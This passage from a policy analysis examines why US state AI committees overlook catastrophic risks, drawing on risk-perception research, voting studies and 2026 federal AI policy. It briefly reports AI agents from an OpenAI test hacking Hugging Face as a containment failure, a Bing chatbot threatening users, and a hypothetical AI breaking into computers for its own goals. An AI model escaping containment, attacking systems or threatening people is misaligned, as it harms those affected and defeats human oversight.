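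Many policy choices are between paying a known cost for a precaution and accepting a small chance of disaster, and the description–experience gap is larger for choices of this kind. The gap could help explain why researchers and state committees write about different harms. Researchers work largely from written accounts of what AI might do, while state officials have seen many cases of fraud but no AI-enabled massacre. But committee members also read reports and consult experts, so they don't judge from experience alone. The gap also doesn't show that the researchers are right, since people who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight.

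### Ignoring a small risk or overpaying to avoid it

People disagree sharply about small risks even when they know the exact odds. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid for insurance against losing $4 of real money, with the probability of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

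*Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), a draft report for the US Environmental Protection Agency about hazardous waste sites, describes an experiment in which people bid for insurance against an unlikely loss. Participants watched the experimenters put 99 white poker chips and one red chip into a bag. Anyone without insurance lost $40 if the red chip was drawn, so the insurance was worth about 40 cents a round. The most common bid was $1, more than twice that, and the second most common was zero.

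McClelland and colleagues explain the split in two steps. People first decide whether a risk is worth thinking about, because nobody can evaluate every small danger. Those who dismiss it pay nothing. The others start from how bad the loss would be and adjust too little for its low probability. Bids also drifted down during long runs of white chips and rose after a red one, although the odds never changed.

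If half of a committee ignores a rare risk and the other half gives it twice the proper weight, the average weight is correct even though every member is wrong. The committee's report may then depend on which members write it.

These experiments used exact odds, unlike AI policy, where the probabilities are vague. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large stakes that found a similar split. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those willing to pay offered more. Uncertainty about AI could therefore increase concern about a catastrophe.

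In laboratory studies, people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones (Slovic and colleagues, 1977, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*). A state committee that covers fraud but leaves out weapons is making a similar choice. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) explains how such neglect could be rational. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and money, and people may decide that it isn't worth the effort. This could easily apply to a small committee with few technical staff.

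In the poker-chip experiment, people who never bought insurance usually ended up with more money than those who always did. McClelland and colleagues concluded that it is better to dismiss rare risks than to worry too much about them. That makes sense for a risk of losing $40 that people face 100 times, but it is poor advice about a disaster that could ruin a society, because nobody would be left to benefit from the money saved in the years before it.

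### When vivid harms get too much attention

Availability can also make people overreact. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argues that when a possible harm provokes strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. (Johnson uses the same term for nearly the opposite error, in which people worry too little about losses that are uncertain.)

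An experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee supports Sunstein's view. Students were typically willing to pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would typically pay $1 and $18. The students took account of probability when thinking about money but almost ignored it when thinking about pain. Mass death is much more frightening than an electric shock, so people who picture it clearly may be willing to pay almost any amount to prevent it.

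Overreaction also happens outside the laboratory. After officials warned of possible volcanic activity near the Mammoth ski area in California, property values fell substantially, according to McClelland and colleagues. The chance of a major eruption was minute, and officials had explained this clearly to residents and the press. The researchers also surveyed people near a hazardous waste site in Monterey Park, California, and found the same split as in the insurance experiments. They acknowledge they can't prove the worried residents wrong, since scientists might have underestimated the danger. The same caution applies to claims that people worry too much about AI.

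The best-known argument that governments overreact to rare harms concerns terrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined the more than $1 trillion in extra money that the United States spent on domestic security in the decade after September 11, 2001. They calculated that the spending would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than four attacks a day, each as damaging as the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing would have been if it had succeeded.

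Supporters of the spending could reply that it deterred attacks nobody knows about, or that it might prevent one enormous attack instead of many small ones. Both are possible, but the spending can't plausibly have deterred four small attacks a day. The second argument is stronger, because the expected loss from an enormous attack depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

Only some of the measures were worth their cost. In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million. By the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life, the doors were a bargain, but the marshals cost almost 13 times what they were worth. A vivid event can therefore lead a government to adopt a precaution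 that is years overdue, along with others that are not worth the money.

Posner argued the opposite about bioterrorism, that the United States spent too little. The two conclusions are compatible. Americans had watched hijacked planes hit buildings but had never seen an engineered epidemic kill millions, and a government that responds to what people can picture could easily overspend on one kind of terrorism and neglect another.

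The theory therefore predicts that people will neglect a catastrophe before anyone has seen one, and may overreact afterward. The poker-chip bids suggest that concern would then fade if nothing else happened. The theory has to specify this timing, because if it allowed either error at any time, it could explain any result. To test the theory, researchers would need to compare policy before and after a major AI disaster and estimate how much attention the risk deserved at each point.

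### Whether officials make the same mistakes

Most participants in Tversky and Kahneman's studies were university or high school students, as were those in Hertwig's and Fox and Hadar's experiments. The insurance experiments show how people handle their own money in a laboratory, and the California findings are about residents and property buyers. Kates's work on flood plains is closer to real decisions about risk. Mueller and Stewart studied what governments bought, but one can't tell from spending alone why officials approved it. For example, politicians may have judged the risk of terrorism correctly and still spent too much because voters demanded it.

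Researchers disagree about whether expertise protects people from these errors. Sunstein thinks experts are less prone to them. Johnson argues that experts are still vulnerable, citing research that found no clear difference between individuals and groups in how much biases affect their decisions. Johnson also cites the legal scholar David Dana, who argues that experts are especially overconfident, and describes how the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gave theoretical reasons why uranium atoms could not split, then changed his mind only after a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. The example shows that a brilliant expert can dismiss something unfamiliar, but not how often experts do so.

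*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews some evidence of similar biases among company managers. Older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage rare risks better, which suggests that experience can correct neglect. But managers often leave a position within a few years, before they are likely to see a rare disaster or have to answer for failing to prevent one. Trout expects AI developers to be especially vulnerable because the industry is young and its founders tend to be optimistic. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has a commercial interest in concluding that insurers could help.

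None of these studies tested people who write AI policy. The state committee reports offer only indirect and mixed evidence. Availability would explain why the kinds of misuse they mention match those in incident records. It does not explain as well why no committee mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. There are few real cases to remember, but films have made machines turning on people easy to picture. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a film about accidental nuclear war could make such a war seem more likely. Films may have had the opposite effect here. Johnson suggests that people struggle to take a planet-destroying collider accident seriously because it sounds like the plot of a bad movie, and committee members may have felt the same way about rogue AI.

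## Elections, public attention and triggering events

A legislator can judge a risk correctly and still leave it out of a policy document. Prevention takes money or political effort now, while the disaster, if it comes at all, will probably come in someone else's term. If prevention works, voters see no disaster and have no reason to thank anyone.

### Short terms and long odds

After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Posner (2011), in *The Japanese Catastrophe*, imagined a politician who looks five years ahead and a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year. The disaster has only about a 5% chance of happening within those five years, so a politician who raised taxes or cut services to pay for a precaution would probably see no benefit from it in that time.

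Short horizons distort decisions most when a precaution has a large initial cost. Suppose a $10 billion sea wall would last 50 years and remove a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion loss. Ignoring interest, it would prevent an expected $50 billion in damage over its life but only $5 billion in the first five years, so a politician who counted only those years would reject it. That politician would accept a warning system that removed the same risk for $500 million a year, because its expected benefit would exceed its cost every year. A rule that developers must test their models before release is more like the warning system, so a short horizon alone doesn't explain why a legislator would leave it out.

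Elections also limit how much a politician can lose from a disaster. The worst voters can do is end the politician's career, whether the disaster kills 1,000 people or 1 million, even though the public loses far more in the larger one.

A year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner also argued in Project Syndicate that officials have so many problems to deal with that they ignore any risk below a high threshold of attention. When a risk crosses borders, he added, each government may wait for a richer one to pay for precautions. A US state might leave engineered epidemics to the federal government for the same reason.

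Posner was unsure how much of this applied to Japan, whose leaders may have thought such a large earthquake too unlikely to justify the cost. He also doubted that voters' concern for their grandchildren would make politicians look further ahead, since older voters defend benefits that younger people pay for.

### Whether voters reward prevention

The economist Andrew Healy and the political scientist Neil Malhotra tested voters' responses in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined results from more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and emergency training. In simplified form, their model was

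V = county effect + year effect + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₋₁

where V is the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party and V₋₁ is its share in the previous election. D, R and P are damage, relief and preparedness per person over the three years before the election, on a logarithmic scale. The county effect allows for lasting differences between places, and the year effect allows for national conditions. The model therefore compares changes in a county's vote with changes in its spending.

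Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. The estimate of β₂ was 0.454, which means that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. For preparedness spending, the estimate of β₃ was −0.136, which is not reliably different from zero. Its standard error of 0.104 implies that preparedness spending won at most about 15% as many votes as the same amount of relief.

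Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. The return on each dollar was therefore

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

The savings continue in later cycles but shrink as projects wear out, and they total about $15 after allowing for interest. These figures are rough, with the standard error implying a range of about $1.60 to $13 for a single cycle. The next dollar would probably save less than the average one because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

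Voters ignored even the preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so short terms that leave the credit to a later president don't fully explain why preparedness failed to win votes. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared protection, and so would most defenses against an AI-enabled epidemic.

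In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

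People can support an imaginary governor without giving anything up, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention on general election ballots. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative measures on all subjects. These results show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly, but 11 measures are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

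Both studies could be right. The survey respondents knew which governor had paid for prevention, but real voters seldom do, because news coverage of a disaster draws attention to relief. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they couldn't test this explanation. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. A legislator who judges the risk of a rare catastrophe correctly might therefore still leave it out of a policy document because they misjudge what voters want.

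Publicity may help politicians win votes for disaster preparation. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

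Research on climate policy is also mixed. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that incumbents gained nothing overall when California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in wildfire areas. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez's *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* found more hopeful evidence in a Mexico City program that helped households through water shortages. Both policies help people cope with a hazard they already know, so the studies are weak evidence of how voters would respond to policies on disasters nobody has seen.

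### Focusing events and policy windows

A legislature can work on only a few problems at a time, so a danger that experts know well can wait for years. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how focusing events can move such a problem up the agenda. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time.

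Attention alone rarely produces a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that officials must see a problem at the same time as someone has a workable proposal and political conditions are favorable. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows tend to close quickly, so people who already have a proposal do better than those who start writing one after the event.

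In January 2005, experts were warning of catastrophic floods in California's Central Valley. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Katrina revealed little about California's levees that engineers didn't know, but supporters of the bonds cited it in their ballot argument.

Public concern can also fade after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. Some of the drop may be due to repairs made in the meantime and to differences between the survey questions.

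Some event precedes almost every law, so timing alone is weak evidence that an event triggered one. A fairer test is whether officials respond more to striking events than to equally informative warnings, and whether they use proposals written before the event.

### The federal response to AI in 2026

At the start of 2026, federal policy mostly aimed to limit AI regulation. President Trump had ordered agencies in December to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In March, the White House asked Congress for laws on children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), none of which concerns rare catastrophes.

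On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to attack computer systems, and a project with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure critical software. By May 20, the White House had drafted an executive order on cybersecurity and advance notice of new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House postponed the signing and revised the draft, and Trump signed the order on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

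The order encourages developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, some in the industry wanted 14, and the final version allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order disclaims any plan to license AI models. PPC Land (2026) compares the order to a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

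In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the attack grew out of an OpenAI test, so it was also a containment failure. On July 23, members of both parties introduced two House bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that sponsors cited the attack when they announced a third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on September 9.

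That same week, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were soon discussing a bill to make developers show that they take reasonable precautions. The leaders of several AI companies then called for slower development. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax and said that existing laws were enough, but that month he also signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies.

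Congress moved slowly on AI legislation. Two House members published a 269-page draft law on June 4 and later split it into separate bills. A House committee approved 11 of these in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House members then left Washington to campaign for the election.

In the November midterms, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety, and that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author began rewriting the bill. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. As of December 4, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas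 could become law.

### Visible events, expert warnings and other causes

Expert warnings had been public for years before the government acted. Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilization, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of things going very badly. The White House prepared its order only after Mythos Preview appeared. A convincing demonstration was enough to get officials' attention, even though nobody had died or lost billions of dollars.

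Mythos Preview was also new evidence about the risk. A government that considered only expected loss would also have had good reason to act in spring 2026, because a serious cyberattack had become more likely. The timing of the order therefore can't show whether officials were reacting to a dramatic event or to better information.

Coxon's resignation is a better test because it added little evidence about the danger, since leaders of AI companies had said similar things before. Yet LaCasse recounts that people familiar with the Senate talks told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main motivation for the bill. The warning apparently had more influence once it became a news event. However, the sources were anonymous, and the talks also followed the Hugging Face attack and came in the same week that OpenAI urged Congress to pass a safety law.

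The bills fit Kingdon's account of prepared proposals well. The FRONTIER Act came from the June 4 draft, which was published before the Hugging Face attack. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) described a Senate bill on evaluating frontier models that was already pending in April. The attack may have helped these proposals gain support, but it can't have been the reason anyone wrote them.

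Other causes affected the timing. The June draft would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models, and the White House had wanted to restrict state AI laws since at least December 2025. Some supporters of a federal law may therefore have cared more about replacing state rules than about preventing a catastrophe. The approaching election gave members of Congress a reason to announce bills in September even though there was almost no time to pass them. An advocate for mandatory audits, quoted by the Associated Press, credits pressure from the states and a more engaged public.

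In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognized problem and many proposals, but not the political conditions to pass a law. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

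Congress responded faster to a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. In late October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected a person close to the company's chief executive of working for China. Within a month, members of both parties were trying to use the annual defense bill to limit chip exports. They had several bills ready and the support of both parties' House leaders, and Congress passes the defense bill every year. These practical advantages probably mattered at least as much as the vividness of the scandal.

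Focusing events can't explain all the attention that federal documents give to severe harms. The documents that Hung and colleagues counted end in January 2026, before Mythos Preview, yet they mention cyberattacks and weapons fairly often. Defense agencies and the committees that oversee them work on weapons whether or not there has been a recent attack. A temporary state committee has no permanent duty of this kind, so its attention to severe harms is more likely to depend on the news. Most of the state reports date from 2025 or earlier, before any of these events.

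### Whether voters care about severe AI risks

Many American voters care about AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In a November exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

These polls are weaker evidence of concern about rare catastrophes. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing a job. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their energy and water use. The Associated Press also reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. That is closer to concern about severe risks, but a person could want human control to prevent everyday mistakes.

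None of these asked people to give anything up, and neither did the questions in Noetel's Australian survey. A better poll would ask whether voters would accept higher taxes, or wait longer for useful AI products, in return for a stated cut in the chance of a deadly epidemic. Gilens and colleagues did mention possible tax increases when they asked about disasters in general, and many people still wanted more spending on prevention.

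In their surveys, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, as Covid-19 became less prominent, but respondents in 2023 still strongly preferred prevention to relief. If concern about AI follows the same course, it will weaken after a quiet year or two but not disappear, and legislators who wait for the next incident before acting will have overestimated how quickly voters forget.

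## Remits, existing law, evidence standards and lobbying

Electoral pressure explains omissions from state committee reports less well than omissions from bills, because many committee members hold no elected office. Members could have taken weapons and cyberattacks seriously but left them out because the state told them to study something else, they assumed older laws covered the problem, they wanted stronger evidence, or they heard mainly from people with other concerns.

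### The questions states gave their committees

Legislatures and governors tell committees what to study, and at least three of the 18 committees had remits that left little room for weapons such as nerve agents. The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 150* (2024) directs a task force to study how state agencies use AI and how that use affects residents' rights, privacy, jobs and economic welfare. In *Executive Order #211*, Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers asked for a plan on the labor market, workforce training and education. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4153* (2024) gave a task force until December 2024 to recommend definitions of AI terms for use in state law.

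California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave state agencies a broader remit. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) gave them 60 days to report on how the government could use generative AI and on its risks, including risks from "bad actors" and risks to public health and safety. The order lists bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the technology's possible malicious uses. In the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), the agencies warned that AI tools may help people design, make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that attackers could engineer dangerous biological materials. These warnings take up a few sentences in a report that is mostly about public services.

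Like the Indiana task force, the California agencies wrote mainly about the government's own use of AI. They probably mentioned weapons because Newsom had asked about malicious actors. But California says it is home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, so its officials may have known about these risks anyway.

Newsom separately ordered state cybersecurity and threat assessment centers to analyze how generative AI could endanger energy infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. They were to give the governor a classified briefing and publish recommendations where they could, including on how to keep AI systems under effective human control. A count of published committee reports misses work like this. The order doesn't show how thorough the analysis was, or whether other states did something similar in private.

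Weapons and national security are mainly federal responsibilities, so a state committee has good reason not to propose rules on weapons design. It has less reason to ignore the subject, because states run public health departments and emergency services and regulate electric utilities, and would have to deal with an epidemic or a long blackout whatever caused it.

Narrow remits can explain only part of the gap. Suppose the Indiana, Wisconsin and Oregon reports all leave out cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Without those three, the share that mention these harms rises from 3 of 18 to 3 of 15, or 20%, still far below the 57% of research documents. The p-value from Fisher's exact test rises from about 0.003 to about 0.02, which weakens the evidence of a difference but doesn't eliminate it. For the committees' share to match the researchers', narrow remits would have to account for 12 or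 13 of the 15 reports that don't mention these harms.

Washington State's AI task force shows that a broad remit may not be enough to draw attention to catastrophic harms. One version of the state legislature's bill directed the task force to examine private and public uses of AI and recommend ways to protect people's safety, privacy and civil rights. According to the task force's *Interim Report* (2025), members divided the work among eight subcommittees on subjects such as education, labor, public safety, health care and consumer protection. The task force met twice in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and published its final report on July 1. The PIA Western Alliance, an insurance trade association, describes the final report's core themes as algorithmic discrimination, transparency and disclosure of training data. Weapons are not among the report's main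 subjects, though it may mention them in passing.

The term "high-risk" may also have led committees to overlook catastrophes. In the PIA Western Alliance's summary, Washington's high-risk uses of AI are in health care, employment, housing, lending and criminal justice. Newsom's order gives the example of decisions about who gets essential goods and services. These decisions can do serious harm, but each one concerns a single person or household. A committee could thoroughly study AI that is high-risk in this sense without considering an event that kills thousands of people at once.

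More recent committees tend to have broad remits. *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026) reviewed 16 bills and resolutions from 2025 that would set up such bodies. Most called for a wide study of AI's risks, governance, effects on work and use in government. The Mississippi AIR Task Force (2026) works under a law that recognizes AI's implications for state and national security.

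Researchers could use these newer reports to test the explanation. If remits matter, committees with broad remits should mention weapons more often than committees with narrow ones that report in the same year. Comparing reports from the same year is important because the events of 2026 could have raised concern everywhere. Minutes showing that a member raised the subject and the chair ruled it out of scope would be even better evidence.

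### Older laws on hacking, weapons and exports

Someone who used AI to shut down a power grid would already be breaking the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to break into a computer or to damage one intentionally with malicious code, whatever tools the attacker uses. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. AGORA's rules exclude both laws because neither is specifically about AI, although prosecutors could use either against an attacker who had help from an AI model.

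These laws mainly punish people who intend to do harm. Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a novice through making a virus, and releases it without testing for that ability. If the company doesn't want anyone to make a weapon, and nobody has yet tried, neither law has much bearing on the release. The company might have to compensate victims, but only after the harm had happened.

Criminal law is an even worse fit for misalignment. If an AI system broke into other computers in pursuit of its own goals, prosecutors might not find anyone who had intended the break-in. Older laws are therefore a poor reason for policy documents to leave out misalignment, the category with the strongest evidence of a gap.

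Export controls apply before anyone has committed an attack. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 items that companies need a license to export to at least some countries. Companies need one to send advanced chips to China, for example. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. But the rules generally don't apply to software or data that anyone can obtain freely. The government could require a license before a developer sends secret model weights abroad, yet it generally couldn't use these rules to stop the developer from publishing the same weights for anyone to use, including attackers.

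The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, has come closest to creating duties for developers before any crime occurs. One section lets the government collect information from companies for national defense. The Biden administration used it to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. Another section protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president approves, which could include agreements on shared safety standards or a slower pace of training. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo, the act was due to expire in September 2025, so these powers depend on Congress renewing it.

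The memo concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. It rates the weapons laws as less promising for this purpose than export controls or the Defense Production Act. The main thing missing from older law is therefore a lasting duty on developers to test their models, secure them and report dangers before anyone gets hurt. Some newer AI laws have begun to impose this duty.

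Older laws probably do not explain what the committees left out, because committees often wrote about fraud and discrimination, which were illegal long before generative AI. A report that mentioned weapons only to explain that existing law was sufficient would support the legal explanation, but it would count as a mention rather than an omission.

Older laws matter more when interpreting the federal count by Hung and colleagues, because Congress may have dealt with a rarely mentioned risk decades ago.

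### How much evidence to require

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science." Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had sent him a letter opposing the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create weapons. Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto, but his message is direct evidence that standards of proof affected a decision about rare catastrophes. It isn't evidence that he had overlooked them, since his 2023 order had named bioterrorism as a possible danger.

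*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. The available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. AI companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. A government that waits for proof of past harm can act on fraud now, but it can act on engineered epidemics only after one has happened.

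Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements next to a passage from the Lofgren letter, remove the subject from each, and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard demands for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay."

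The comparison shows that people with money at stake can misuse a reasonable principle, but not that those who want more evidence about AI are doing so. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had published a report on it the year before. The evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is much weaker, and Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit. Casper and colleagues also chose historical cases in which the warnings proved correct, whereas a fair test would include false alarms.

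Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors make the opposing case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argue that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They call for more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. They also call for lists of risks and possible policies, and for a plan that matches policies to different conditions.

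Their standard makes most sense for rules that would be expensive or hard to reverse. If a government had banned a class of models because of the forecasts made before Active Site's trial, it would have given up the models' benefits to prevent a much smaller danger than it believed it faced. But forecasters have underestimated AI too, so waiting for evidence could leave a government unprepared.

Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's proposals are too vague to act on. They also report that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded AI companies. A later note acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. These interests are relevant to judging the article, but they don't make its argument wrong.

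The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on releasing certain models would be substantive regulation, while a duty to register them would be process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. If a registration rule covers too many developers, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a small burden compared with the dangers the rule might reveal.

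They propose 15 such goals, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Records from developers | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
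| Outside scrutiny | Public access to redacted records and government access to full ones; power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
| Warnings and tracing | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025 the United States had only the first of these in place, and that none of the seven governments they reviewed let courts compare developers' records. They respond to the objection that the rules would burden companies by saying that major developers had already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. They also address the possible concern that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

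Bommasani and colleagues also support a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring, but they don't specify what role regulators should play. The main disagreement is therefore whether governments should make these measures compulsory now. The case for doing so is strong, because the measures are fairly cheap and would help even if the risk turned out to be small. They would still leave a lot unknown, since a developer's records can show what a model can do but not how many people want to use it for mass murder.

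High standards of evidence explain the veto better than they explain the committee reports. Mentioning a danger in an advisory report commits a state to nothing, so it needs little proof. The Indiana General Assembly told its task force to assess "documented and potential" risks, and the California agencies cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI could affect 300 million jobs. If committees accepted forecasts about jobs but required past cases for weapons, they applied different standards to different harms. A report that explicitly set weapons aside for lack of evidence would help show whether any committee did this.

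### Who advised the committees

AI companies and other businesses had a large role in several committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outside participants in New Jersey came from industry, 11 from academia and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's task force heard from people at Microsoft and Google. When Wisconsin's task force met in October 2023, the featured speakers were a state economist and employees of Google, Microsoft and the research firm Gartner, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Gov. Evers Announces Appointments to Governor’s Task Force*.

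Industry did not dominate every committee. The Oregon Legislative Assembly reserved three of 14 seats for business associations. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists 19 members on that state's committee, four of whom represent the software, technology, retail and hospitality industries. A Salesforce director holds the seat for the LGBTQ+ community. The other members include legislators, state officials, a police chief, a labor leader and a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

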